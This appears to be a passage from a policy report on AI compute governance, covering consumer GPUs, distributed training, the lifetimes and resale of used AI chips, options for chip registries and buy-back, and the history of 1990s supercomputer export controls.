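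Epoch AI has published no newer measurement for a single gaming card. Its *Open-weight models* lists several 2026 results for open models of all sizes, including a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. But the best of these models are far too big for one card. GLM-5, an earlier model in the series that leads on cyber capabilities, has 744 billion parameters, about 19 times as many as one card can hold.

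One forecast suggests that the lag has grown. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, by late 2027. That would put the card roughly a year and a half behind an open model that already trailed the closed ones, though Osman considers the estimate conservative. The stakes are higher than in 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

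Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. Even a two-year lag would be short compared with the decades a control might have to last. However, the conclusion depends on someone with a large cluster training the models and publishing them, because people cannot yet train such models on gaming cards.

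### Training over ordinary networks

Developers pay more for data-center chips than for gaming cards with the same total arithmetic speed because training also needs fast links between chips and a lot of memory. At its rated 16-bit speed, an RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion operations a second, so 55,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. At $2,500 each, they would cost about $140 million. The 12,000 H100s needed for the same run would cost $400 million at their launch price.

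In the usual training method, each group of chips works on different text, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges the result with the other groups before continuing. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 140 GB. The table gives the time to send that amount once in one direction. The H100 figure assumes 450 GB a second, half the two-way total of 900 GB a second given in GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*.

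| Connection | Speed in one direction | Time to send 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Fast home internet | 1 gigabit/s | 19 minutes |
| Very fast home internet | 10 gigabits/s | 2 minutes |
| Gaming card's slot | 64 GB/s | 2 seconds |
| H100's links | 450 GB/s | 0.3 seconds |

A typical run repeats the exchange hundreds of thousands of times. A model that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens and processes 4 million before each exchange needs 350,000 exchanges. These would take about 30 hours over the H100's links but more than 12 years over a 1-gigabit connection, and the chips would be idle for most of that time.

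Researchers have reduced this traffic by having each group train alone for many steps before combining its changes with the others'. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same run would need 700 exchanges, and the waiting time would fall from 12 years to nine days. Using fewer bits for each number sent reduces the time further. The groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the final model can be somewhat worse than if the groups exchanged changes at every step, and this gap tends to grow as more groups join.

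Exchanging data only rarely does not solve the memory problem. During training, a computer usually stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, because it keeps the weights, their pending changes and some running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.1 TB, or 35 gaming cards with 32 GB each, at every site that trains its own copy. One such card can train only about 2 billion parameters. The method therefore works much better for linking small clusters than for linking individual gaming cards.

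The largest runs so far fit that description. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents, using up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s. In March 2026 the Covenant project announced a 72-billion-parameter model, trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training it took about 5 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as Prime Intellect's run but only about a two-hundredth as many as a recent frontier run.

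These projects are a bigger problem for inspectors than for the leading developers. A server with eight H100s is half the size that MIRI's proposed treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, but 14 of them linked together form a cluster of 112 chips. A treaty might soon need to cover the connections between small sites as well as the sites themselves. Those connections get harder to detect as the sites exchange less data.

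Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, needs even less communication between machines. Scattered machines can make the attempts and send back the text, which is tiny compared with the model's weights. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, fast links may become less important for part of training.

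### Which barriers could last twenty years

One way to run a model on several chips is to split every layer among them, which typically requires two exchanges per layer, or 160 exchanges per token for a model with 80 layers. If the chips were divided between Beijing and Singapore, where a round trip takes at least 30 milliseconds, each token would take nearly five seconds. Faster internet cannot fix this, because distance sets a physical minimum on the delay. But the delay affects only machines that are far apart and must stay closely synchronized. Gaming cards stacked in one garage avoid it, and buyers combined ordinary processors in much the same way in the 1990s.

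The lack of fast links on gaming cards is a commercial choice. Nvidia's RTX 3090 (2020) had a connector for linking two cards directly, but its successor, the RTX 4090 (2022), did not. Their small memory is largely a choice too. Workshops in China have refitted RTX 4090s with 48 GB, twice what Nvidia installed. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, enough for a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1. Its memory bandwidth was less than half that of an RTX 5090, but adequate for one user.

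Nvidia has a strong reason to limit its gaming cards. If they had 180 GB of memory and fast links between cards, many companies would buy them instead of data-centre chips that cost more than ten times as much. GMI Cloud, which rents out data-centre chips, points out that Nvidia's licence for its gaming software also restricts use in data centres. The licence deters companies that fear a lawsuit, but it would not stop a private group or a hostile government.

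A compute control that relies on Nvidia limiting the memory and interconnect of its consumer cards depends on Nvidia's market power. If AMD, Intel, Apple or a Chinese company sold cheap cards with much more memory, Nvidia would have to respond or lose customers. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) discourages this for now, but manufacturers are building more capacity, and a collapse in AI spending could leave them looking for other buyers. Governments could require limits on consumer memory and interconnect, though workstation owners and game developers would object, and some suppliers would be outside their reach.

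After twenty years of growth at the older trend, a gaming card would have about 1 TB of memory and more bandwidth than six B200s. If capacity instead kept growing at the much slower pace seen since 2020, the card would have about 120 GB, 50% more than an H100. Even then, its owner could run a model several times as large as a gaming card can hold today, and that model would benefit from two more decades of better algorithms. A single card with 1 TB might at best be able to train a 70-billion-parameter model, and one with 120 GB could not. A group that wanted to train its own model would therefore still need to gather many cards in one place or find partners who had done so.

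## How long AI chips last and where used ones go

A group that wants to train its own model could also buy used data-centre chips. A used H100 still has 80 GB of memory and the fast links that gaming cards lack. How many of these chips reach the second-hand market, and how soon, depends on how long their first owners keep them. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks for good. Its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts. Its useful life ends when it is no longer worth the cost of running, which is usually when the owner gets rid of it.

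### How often chips fail

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s (Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100) in 895 days, or about 0.4% a year, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.8% a year. Because only two H100s were replaced, the true H100 rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. The chips were also used fairly lightly, with the A100s busy 51% of the time and the H100s 41%.

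Some widely quoted failure rates are much higher because they count interruptions. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and memory stopped the run 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that this is about nine events a year for every hundred chips, but most memory errors need only a restart. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failures at a rate of 2% to 5% a month. Many needed repair by the vendor, but repaired machines return to service.

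The worst record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. Its GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, so *GATE* assumes that compute wears out at a rate of 0.3 a year. But the replacements that Oak Ridge installed in 2017 lasted much longer, so the original units may have been unusually fragile. A GPU's position in the machine may also have affected how long it lasted. Earlier work had suggested this, so *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) modelled failure times for more than 30,000 Titan GPUs.

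Cloud companies usually retire chips that still work. Zeoli reports that Google and Microsoft dropped Nvidia's K80 after about seven years, and that Microsoft dropped the V100 after eight. Google shut down its last P100s, a 2016 design, in September 2026. Nvidia also stops supporting old chips. In August 2025 it left the V100's generation out of a new version of CUDA, the software that programs run on. Owners can keep using an older version, but that version may not run the newest models. The oldest H100s have been in service for only about four years, so nobody yet knows how well they will work after fifteen years.

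### The dispute over accounting lives

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all lengthened the accounting lives of their servers in the first half of the 2020s. Amazon went from three years in 2019 to six in 2024, and the other two went from four years to six in 2023, according to a table from theCUBE Research. In early 2025, Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years back to five because AI technology was developing faster. In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026).

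Microsoft still assumed a useful life of two to six years for servers and network equipment in its 2026 financial year, according to the company filing cited in Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Fortune (2026) reported that the increase from 15 to 25 years Microsoft announced in July 2026 applies to data-centre buildings.

A longer accounting life lowers the expense a company reports each year and raises its profit. The investor Michael Burry estimated in late 2025 that the big cloud companies would understate this expense by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He thinks an accounting life of two to three years is realistic. According to The National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because they have seen how long the chips last and how heavily they are used.

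Cooper does not find the longer lives unreasonable, partly because companies have different plans for replacing the same equipment. A company that assumes too long a life for its equipment also has to report the loss eventually. Amazon took about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

Brightman, whose analysis Fortune (2026) reported, treats a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its operating expenses, the yearly share of its purchase price and the cost of capital. That is a sensible test of whether the chip was a good investment, but an owner who has already paid for it will keep running it as long as the revenue exceeds the operating cost. Burry and Brightman could therefore be right about the companies' profits even if the chips stay in service twice as long as they expect. Rajgopal (2026) similarly says in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a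 chip can be economically obsolete while its owner is still using it.

Loan defaults could bring used chips onto the market sooner. Zeoli notes that borrowers repay loans secured on GPUs over three to five years. If AI revenue collapsed and borrowers defaulted, lenders might sell large numbers of fairly new chips at once.

### When replacing an old chip pays

An old chip is worth running until buying and running a new one to do the same work would cost less than running the old one. The old chip's purchase price doesn't matter because its owner has already spent that money.

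An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, networking and cooling. Running it nonstop for a year uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $860 at 7 cents each.

Suppose a new chip lasts five years and uses half as much electricity as an H100 for the same work. Replacing the H100 would save $430 a year, or about $2,150 over the new chip's life, so the replacement is worthwhile only if the same computing power costs less than that to buy. At the GB300's performance per dollar, it costs about $11,000, so an owner who pays only for electricity would save money by keeping the H100.

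The table shows how old an H100 would be when replacing it starts to pay, if its owner bought it for $26,000 and price-performance then grew steadily. The last two columns show how many chips would still work at that age, the first using Delta's H100 failure rate and the second using Titan's. Both assume a constant failure rate, which is optimistic for very old hardware.

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Age when replacement pays | Still working at Delta's rate | Still working at Titan's rate |
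|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 6 years | 95% | 15% |
| 32% | 9 years | 93% | 7% |
| 16% | 17 years | 87% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 26 years | 81% | Almost none |

If progress is fast and chips are as reliable as Delta's, owners retire nearly all of them while they still work. If progress is slow, owners may run a chip until it fails, and with no progress they have no financial reason to replace it sooner. The nine-year figure, which uses the long-run growth rate, is close to the age at which the cloud companies have retired old chips.

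Zeoli estimates that keeping an A100 running costs about 40 cents an hour, of which only 5 cents is power and most of the rest is data centre space. At that rate, an H100 would cost $3,500 a year to keep running. If a new chip halved this total, replacing the old one would pay off after about three years with 49% growth and four with 32%. These ages are fairly close to Burry's estimate, so the argument over chip lifetimes is partly about how much owners pay for space.

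Owners can therefore make different decisions about the same chip. A cloud company that is short of space might sell an H100 after four years to a buyer with an empty warehouse and cheap power, who could run it profitably for several more. Buyers who don't need full speed can also wait longer to upgrade. *CarbonSim* (2026) found that newer servers may save energy only under heavy use, so older ones can remain competitive for lighter work.

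The rule assumes that the owner can get a new chip. Owners who can't get one because of export controls will keep their old chips for as long as those chips have any use.

### What old chips earn and sell for

The rent for an H100 fell from more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 to $3.60 in early 2025, according to Zeoli, and was $2.75 in mid-September 2026. In Zeoli's example, an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, brings in about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. The calculation assumes the chip is rented out 70% of the time at short-term rents, so an owner who signed long contracts at lower prices would have earned less.

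Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 when it first offered the chip in 2020, and an A100 now rents for $1.02 to $1.58. The price has fallen by about 18% a year, but even $1.02 is more than twice Zeoli's estimate of the running cost. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, when the design will be nine years old.

The shortage of newer chips has helped keep older ones in demand. Sarı found that the median advertised rent for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, which include the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts through 2028, and others dividing up their clusters and subletting them.

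Resale prices are harder to establish. IntuitionLabs lists resale among more than two dozen ways to buy or rent H100s, but Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that swing as supply moves between shortage and glut.

Rents give a rough idea of what a used chip is worth. At $1.30 an hour and 70% use, an A100 earns about $5,500 a year after running costs. If its rent keeps falling by 18% a year, it will earn about $12,500 over three years. A buyer planning to run it for that long would lose money by paying more than this for the chip and its share of a server.

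### Where used chips go

An owner can move an old chip to easier work, sell it, give it away, store it or scrap it. Computing centres that process data for ATLAS, a particle physics experiment, keep machines with ordinary processors well past their warranties and take parts from failing ones to keep others running, according to *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025). Even so, less than 10% of the processors running the experiment's software are more than ten years old. Some centres donate old machines to groups with lighter workloads.

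US export rules classify a chip by its performance, whatever its age. A used H100 needs the same licence for China as a new one, even if the seller is a foreign company that bought it legally. But a sale between two American companies normally needs no export licence. A chip can pass through several owners in the US before someone ships it abroad, and the company that first bought it may not know where it went.

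Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100s' worth of compute into China through 2025. They were probably trading in new chips, because few H100s had reached retirement age by then. Zeoli calculates that if a fleet grows by 50% a year, 61% of its chips are two years old or younger. Used AI chips may therefore not become available in large numbers until several years after the boom in sales.

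No public register shows who owns these chips. The register in the Chip Security Act would be optional and cover only exports. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software produces signed reports only for Blackwell and newer chips, so those reports will not help investigators trace the A100s and H100s that reach the second-hand market first.

### How many chips could change hands by 2036

Buyers spent about $125 billion, in 2025 dollars, on about 4.3 million H100 and closely related H200 chips from 2023 to 2025. The chip count comes from dividing Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly spending on these chips by its price figures. If first owners keep the chips for six years, and 5% fail by then, about 4.1 million working chips will become available second-hand between 2029 and 2031.

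By the end of 2025, the world had bought about 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips of all types. If first owners kept them for the same six years, all the chips sold by the end of 2030 would leave their first owners by the end of 2036. Before subtracting chips that fail, that would be about 37 million H100-equivalents if cumulative sales grew by 20% a year until 2030, and about 114 million if they grew by 50% a year. But if progress slowed so much that owners kept their chips for 17 or 26 years, few would change hands by 2036 unless the owners went bankrupt.

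Many of these chips would be of little use to an outside buyer. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had deployed two to three million of its own Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, about half of them at two sites for Anthropic. Amazon could later sell them, but a buyer would also need suitable servers and software. The same dataset includes about 1.25 million Huawei chips from 2024 and 2025. Most of these are probably already in China, where American resale rules would have little effect on them. Nvidia's chips are the most likely to end up with outside buyers, because many developers already know how to use them.

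### Whether old chips still matter

A small group will not reach the frontier with old chips. Matching the present capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, would take 1.5 million H100s, or more than a third of all the H100s and H200s sold through 2025. By the time their owners retire those chips, the leaders will have much more computing capacity than that.

Used chips could matter more to a country that cannot make or import good ones. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 is only half as fast as an H100, so even a four-year-old Nvidia design is an improvement. Chinese companies will have less reason to seek out used H100s if the United States keeps allowing China to buy H200s, and more reason if it stops.

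Used chips are most worrying if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability. The 12,000 H100s needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days cost about $400 million at launch. An owner who pays only for power would replace them at a price of $2,150 each. At that price, all 12,000 would cost $26 million, and electricity for the 100 days would add just under $3 million. Someone would have to divert only about 0.3% of the H100s and H200s sold so far.

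Running so many old chips together would take skill. At the rate Meta experienced with Llama 3, faulty GPUs and memory would interrupt a run on 12,000 chips about three times a day. Experienced teams can handle this by saving their progress often and keeping spare machines. Inexperienced teams may lose much more time. *ReviveMoE* cites an earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, where dealing with failures took up 56% of the training time. A loss that large would roughly double the length or cost of the run, but it might not stop a determined group.

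Slower progress in new chips would put fewer used ones on the market, but each would stay competitive for longer.

### What registries and buy-back would cost

A registry would probably be the cheapest way to keep track of used chips. It would record each chip's serial number and owner, and owners would have to report any sales, including domestic ones. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so regulators could cover most of it by starting with them. If registration and occasional inspections cost $100 per chip over its life, covering the 4.3 million H100s and H200s would cost $430 million, or about 0.3% of what buyers paid for them.

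The records would become less reliable as chips passed to smaller owners. An owner could report a chip as scrapped and then sell it or store it in a warehouse, where it would not attract attention by drawing power. Inspectors would have to count stored chips as well as those in use.

Governments could also buy old chips. At $2,000 to $10,000 each, all 4.3 million would cost between $9 billion and $43 billion. But governments would have to compete with illegal buyers. Someone who needs 12,000 chips could offer twice the going price of $2,150 and spend only $26 million more than at the going price. To match that offer for every owner, governments would have to spend another $9 billion.

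A refundable deposit would be cheaper for taxpayers. The first buyer might pay a $3,000 deposit on each new chip, and whoever handed the chip in would get the money. A smuggler would then have to offer at least $3,000 more than the chip was otherwise worth. Governments would still have to pay for chips already sold, because those carry no deposit.

Certified destruction makes diversion impossible if the certificate is accurate. An inspector would match the chip's serial number to the registry and watch the chip go through a shredder. Shredding would cost little compared with the value of a working chip. An A100 destroyed today could otherwise have earned about $5,500 a year after running costs, and universities and small companies would lose a source of cheap computing.

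Governments could reduce that loss by letting owners resell chips to registered buyers and requiring destruction only when no registered buyer wants them. If price-performance grows 49% a year, most chips might become unwanted within ten years, but at 10% growth inspectors might have to track the same chip for 25 years.

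## What happened to earlier export controls on supercomputers

The United States restricted exports of powerful computers throughout the Cold War and continued to do so in the 1990s, when processors became cheap, dealers sold them worldwide and owners resold old machines. Between 1991 and 2002, the government raised the legal limit on the power of exported computers almost a thousandfold. This is only one case, but it is the best evidence on how long such controls last because no other compute control has run through decades of falling hardware costs.

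### Why the controls worked at first

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, a committee to coordinate controls on exports of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Supercomputers were especially easy to control because they were large, manufacturers made few of them, and buyers depended on the manufacturer's support long after delivery (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). A country could hardly acquire one and use it in secret, and Goodman and colleagues knew of few cases in which a hostile country had done so.

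Soviet engineers could not make fast processors, so they combined many slow ones. The most powerful computer the Soviet Union produced in series, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, performed 94 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractions) per second. The American Cray-1 of the mid-1970s had a theoretical peak of 160 million. Export controls were only part of the reason for the Soviet lag, since the country's microelectronics industry was weak anyway.

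Other historians of the period think the controls worked less well. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and that control regimes tend to grow over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a semiconductor smuggling operation from 1977 to 1980 and a diversion of VAX computers in 1983, and says both helped Soviet missile and aerospace designers. But smuggling can help particular weapons programmes without closing the overall gap in computing, and the Soviet Union was still about a decade behind in the computers it could build itself.

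The first Crays appeared in the mid-1970s, and Johnston dates the end of effective control to the mid to late 1980s. Controls on these machines therefore worked well for a decade or slightly more.

### A limit that kept rising

In the early 1990s, regulators began to measure computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated it from the speed of a machine's processing elements and the length of the numbers it handled, with a small allowance for how fast data moved inside it. Like total processing performance (TPP) today, MTOPS gave every machine a single score that did not depend on its software.

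McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the main changes in the limit.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS | What the limit covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | General definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (2,000 for military buyers) |
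| 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for supercomputer exports. Western Europe and Japan were in the first tier and needed no licences. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel were in the third. Countries in the fourth, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy practically nothing.

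The export control limit doubled about every 13 months between 1991 and 2002. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991. Many of them would have needed an export licence for sale to a civilian buyer in China five years earlier.

Manufacturers pushed for these increases. By 1993 workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, had reached the 195-MTOPS limit, and their makers complained of losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean companies outside CoCom. President Clinton had courted the computer industry during the 1992 campaign and relaxed the controls in his first year. In January 2001, just before leaving office, he said he favoured ending them because no meaningful measure was available, but a 1997 law required him to keep them.

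### Where the Stanford study drew the line

The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned the 1995 study that introduced the two-bound test. Goodman and colleagues argued that the controls made sense only if three premises held: some problems of great importance to national security required high-performance computers, hostile countries had the scientific and military ability to pursue those problems, and the computers had features that made control possible.

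A computer's size, age, price, sales channels and ease of upgrading all affected how hard it was to control. A desktop machine is easier to move than one that needs liquid cooling and its own power supply. Age matters because owners resell old machines and manufacturers lose track of them. Manufacturers thought that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units.

Silicon Graphics' Challenge computers failed on nearly every count. The company had sold several thousand, many through other firms. A buyer could get a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and later add processors until it matched a version that cost more than $1 million. The manufacturer might know where a machine was but not how many processors it held. Goodman and colleagues assumed that machines of this kind became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale.

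On that basis they put the lower bound of controllability at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. Looking for military uses just above the bound, they found a group of research and development uses that started at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of operational uses that started at about 10,000. The operational uses included detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles. That left a range of less than a factor of two for a viable threshold in 1995, and they expected the lower bound to pass the starting points of both groups within five years.

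Some important work needed much less computing power. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, had used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. In 1998 the US Department of Energy found that India and Pakistan might be able to use machines of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS for their nuclear programmes, because they now had data from test explosions. Machines in that range were already below the lowest level that Goodman and colleagues thought could be controlled.

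In a 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They could easily find military uses for powerful computers, but it was harder to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue effectively, and that a shortage of computers whose export could be controlled would severely delay.

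### What the auditors disputed

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thought the evidence for relaxing the controls was thin. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO objected that Goodman and colleagues had called the cost of tracking machines intolerable without calculating it, and that their range of 200 to several thousand units was too vague to define what was uncontrollable. Their study also didn't assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, although its sponsors had asked for this. Goodman replied that the government did not have enough data. The researchers also had only about three months for the project.

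GAO surveyed foreign suppliers and found that countries such as China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from them without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and the Japanese, German and British manufacturers faced export controls similar to American ones. GAO also asked American agencies whether any country of concern had illegally upgraded an exported machine, and the agencies offered no evidence of this.

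These findings weaken the case for giving up so soon, but they do not refute the lower bound, because Goodman and colleagues were mainly worried about American machines that passed through dealers and second-hand buyers. At a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), GAO said the Commerce Department had replied that counting foreign manufacturers was an outdated way to judge availability. GAO noted that the department's own annual report had called for control levels above foreign availability.

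It is also unclear how accurate the Stanford forecast was. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) said in 1998 that the forecast had proved correct, because machines above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997. That was an easy test, since the study had already described machines twice that fast as uncontrollable in 1995. By late 2000, however, the government expected manufacturers to sell four-processor computers of about 24,000 MTOPS, so the forecast of more than 16,000 for the end of the decade was at least plausible.

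The relaxed rules also relied on exporters to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, Chinese buyers acquired 77 machines without individual licences. An IBM subsidiary admitted to illegal exports and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million in a case involving 17 computers sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute through a distributor in Hong Kong. American officials could visit some buyers afterwards, but these visits usually confirmed only where the computer was, not how it was being used. By January 2002, they still had about 700 checks to do in China.

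### How linked computers overtook the limit

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had linked readily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The fastest mass-market processors then reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty of them added up to 70,000. None of the parts needed an export licence. A computing centre in India advertised a cluster design even though it was on the American list of buyers that might divert technology to weapons programmes.

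GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. Government advisers had examined three replacements for MTOPS, the measure of computing speed used to set the limits, but under any of them a buyer could still have kept each machine below the limit and linked more of them.

Goodman and colleagues discussed clusters in 1995 but deliberately left them out of the lower bound. The networks between workstations were then ten to a hundred times worse than the links inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on work that splits into independent parts, such as image analysis, but badly on work such as weather prediction, where the processors constantly exchange results. A 70,000-MTOPS cluster was therefore less useful than a single machine with the same score.

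Clusters were also harder to run than to build, officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. The Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster could not match a stand-alone supercomputer, while the State Department maintained that clustering had made effective control impossible. Both positions have some merit. Clustering made the legal limit easy to evade, but doing so still took time and skilled labour, and the controls were partly meant to cause delay.

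Raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS gave up much of that delay. The White House justified the increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making them. It also found that machines at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

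If the lower bound had kept rising at the rate Goodman and colleagues forecast, it would have reached roughly 30,000 MTOPS by early 2002, less than a sixth of the new limit. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group that replaced CoCom, still had a limit of 28,000. They agreed to raise it to 190,000 that December, and the United States made that the general control level a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003). Falling costs made some increase unavoidable, and clusters justified a larger one, but part of the rise happened because officials accepted the industry's sales forecasts without checking them.

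In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into law through *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), after the Wassenaar members had agreed to it. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006) reports the government's explanation that the new formula better distinguished special-order supercomputers from ordinary commercial systems. The formula was poorly suited to later AI chips because they do most of their work on much shorter numbers.

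### Suppliers and the size of machines

The processors of the 1990s came from few sources, as AI chips do today. This concentration is one of the main reasons to expect current controls to last longer, but it did not preserve the earlier ones. Almost all the processors in parallel supercomputers were American designs, because a competitive processor cost billions of dollars to develop. Only the market for personal computers and workstations was large enough to repay that cost, so the makers had to sell the same processors, or close variants, to everyone. The United States could hardly restrict these chips without destroying the market that paid for them, and in 2003 it removed controls on most general-purpose processors.

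AI chips differ in this respect, because data centres now buy enough accelerators to pay for developing them. But if AI spending collapsed and chipmakers needed consumers again, the situation would be more like the 1990s.

A single H100 is uncontrollable by the standards of the Stanford study because it is small, resellers sell it, and buyers have acquired millions of H100s and similar chips. Goodman and colleagues also observed that sales grew sharply once the basic version of a machine cost less than about half a million dollars, because universities and company departments could then afford it. That threshold is roughly $1 million in today's money, or the launch price of about thirty H100s.

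A data centre with 100,000 chips is more like an early Cray supercomputer, because few exist, nobody can move one, and most owners need the supplier's help. Controls on AI could therefore last much longer if they only have to cover large data centres rather than every chip.

Buyers can link permitted AI chips as they linked ordinary computers in 2000, but far more effectively, because the chips are designed to be linked. *The H20 Problem*, a report by the American think tank IFP, warned that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were due to receive more than 1.3 million H20s, an Nvidia chip suited to running finished models. It predicted that many would end up in supercomputers that American rules prohibit, and reported that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. Today's rules cover the combined machine, which the MTOPS limits did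 not, but regulators still have to find out what a buyer has built.

### The appetite for scale and specialised memory

Military users of the 1990s often did not want the largest machine available. Nobody ordered the largest parallel supercomputers that manufacturers offered, because customers with fixed budgets preferred cheaper systems. The computing power needed for a given problem stayed the same or fell, so more and more military work became possible on machines that anyone could buy. By 2004 an ordinary desktop had at least six times the computing power used to design the F-22.

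Frontier AI developers behave very differently. The performance of their leading supercomputers has doubled every nine months. Goodman and colleagues expected the performance of computers that couldn't be effectively controlled to double about every two and a half years, which is close to the long-run rate for GPU price-performance. Controls that protect a lead may therefore last longer than the supercomputer controls did, but controls meant to prevent a fixed dangerous capability would face the same problem as controls meant to prevent others from designing an aircraft like the F-22.

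AI controls are somewhat harder to get around than the 1990s controls were, because a competitive AI cluster needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarce. Clusters in the 1990s used parts from ordinary shops. The need for HBM gives only partial protection, however. IFP reports that Huawei stockpiled it before export controls took effect.

Specialised parts also don't stay ahead of ordinary ones forever. In 1995 a workstation with one processor could match or beat a single-processor Cray Y-MP from the late 1980s, even though the Cray was built for scientific computing and the workstation's processor was built for a much larger market.

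### Whether the controls created competitors

Lewis argues in CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* that the MTOPS limits encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry and that AI controls will do the same. The clearest example from the period is India, which bought a Cray for its weather service in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by the price and the conditions, Indian engineers built their own supercomputer, the Param 8600, from 64 processing units that used commercially available chips. They introduced it in 1992, with a peak speed about nine times that of the Cray-1.

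Russia had a longer tradition of building supercomputers and faced similar restrictions, but nearly all its programmes ran out of money and collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up. The restrictions therefore produced a competitor only where a government or industry could pay for one. China can, and its AI companies are large customers for domestic chips. However, the Indian engineers could buy the processors they needed on the open market, while Huawei has to get its best chips from factories without EUV machines. This makes China's task much harder than India's was, even though China has far more money.

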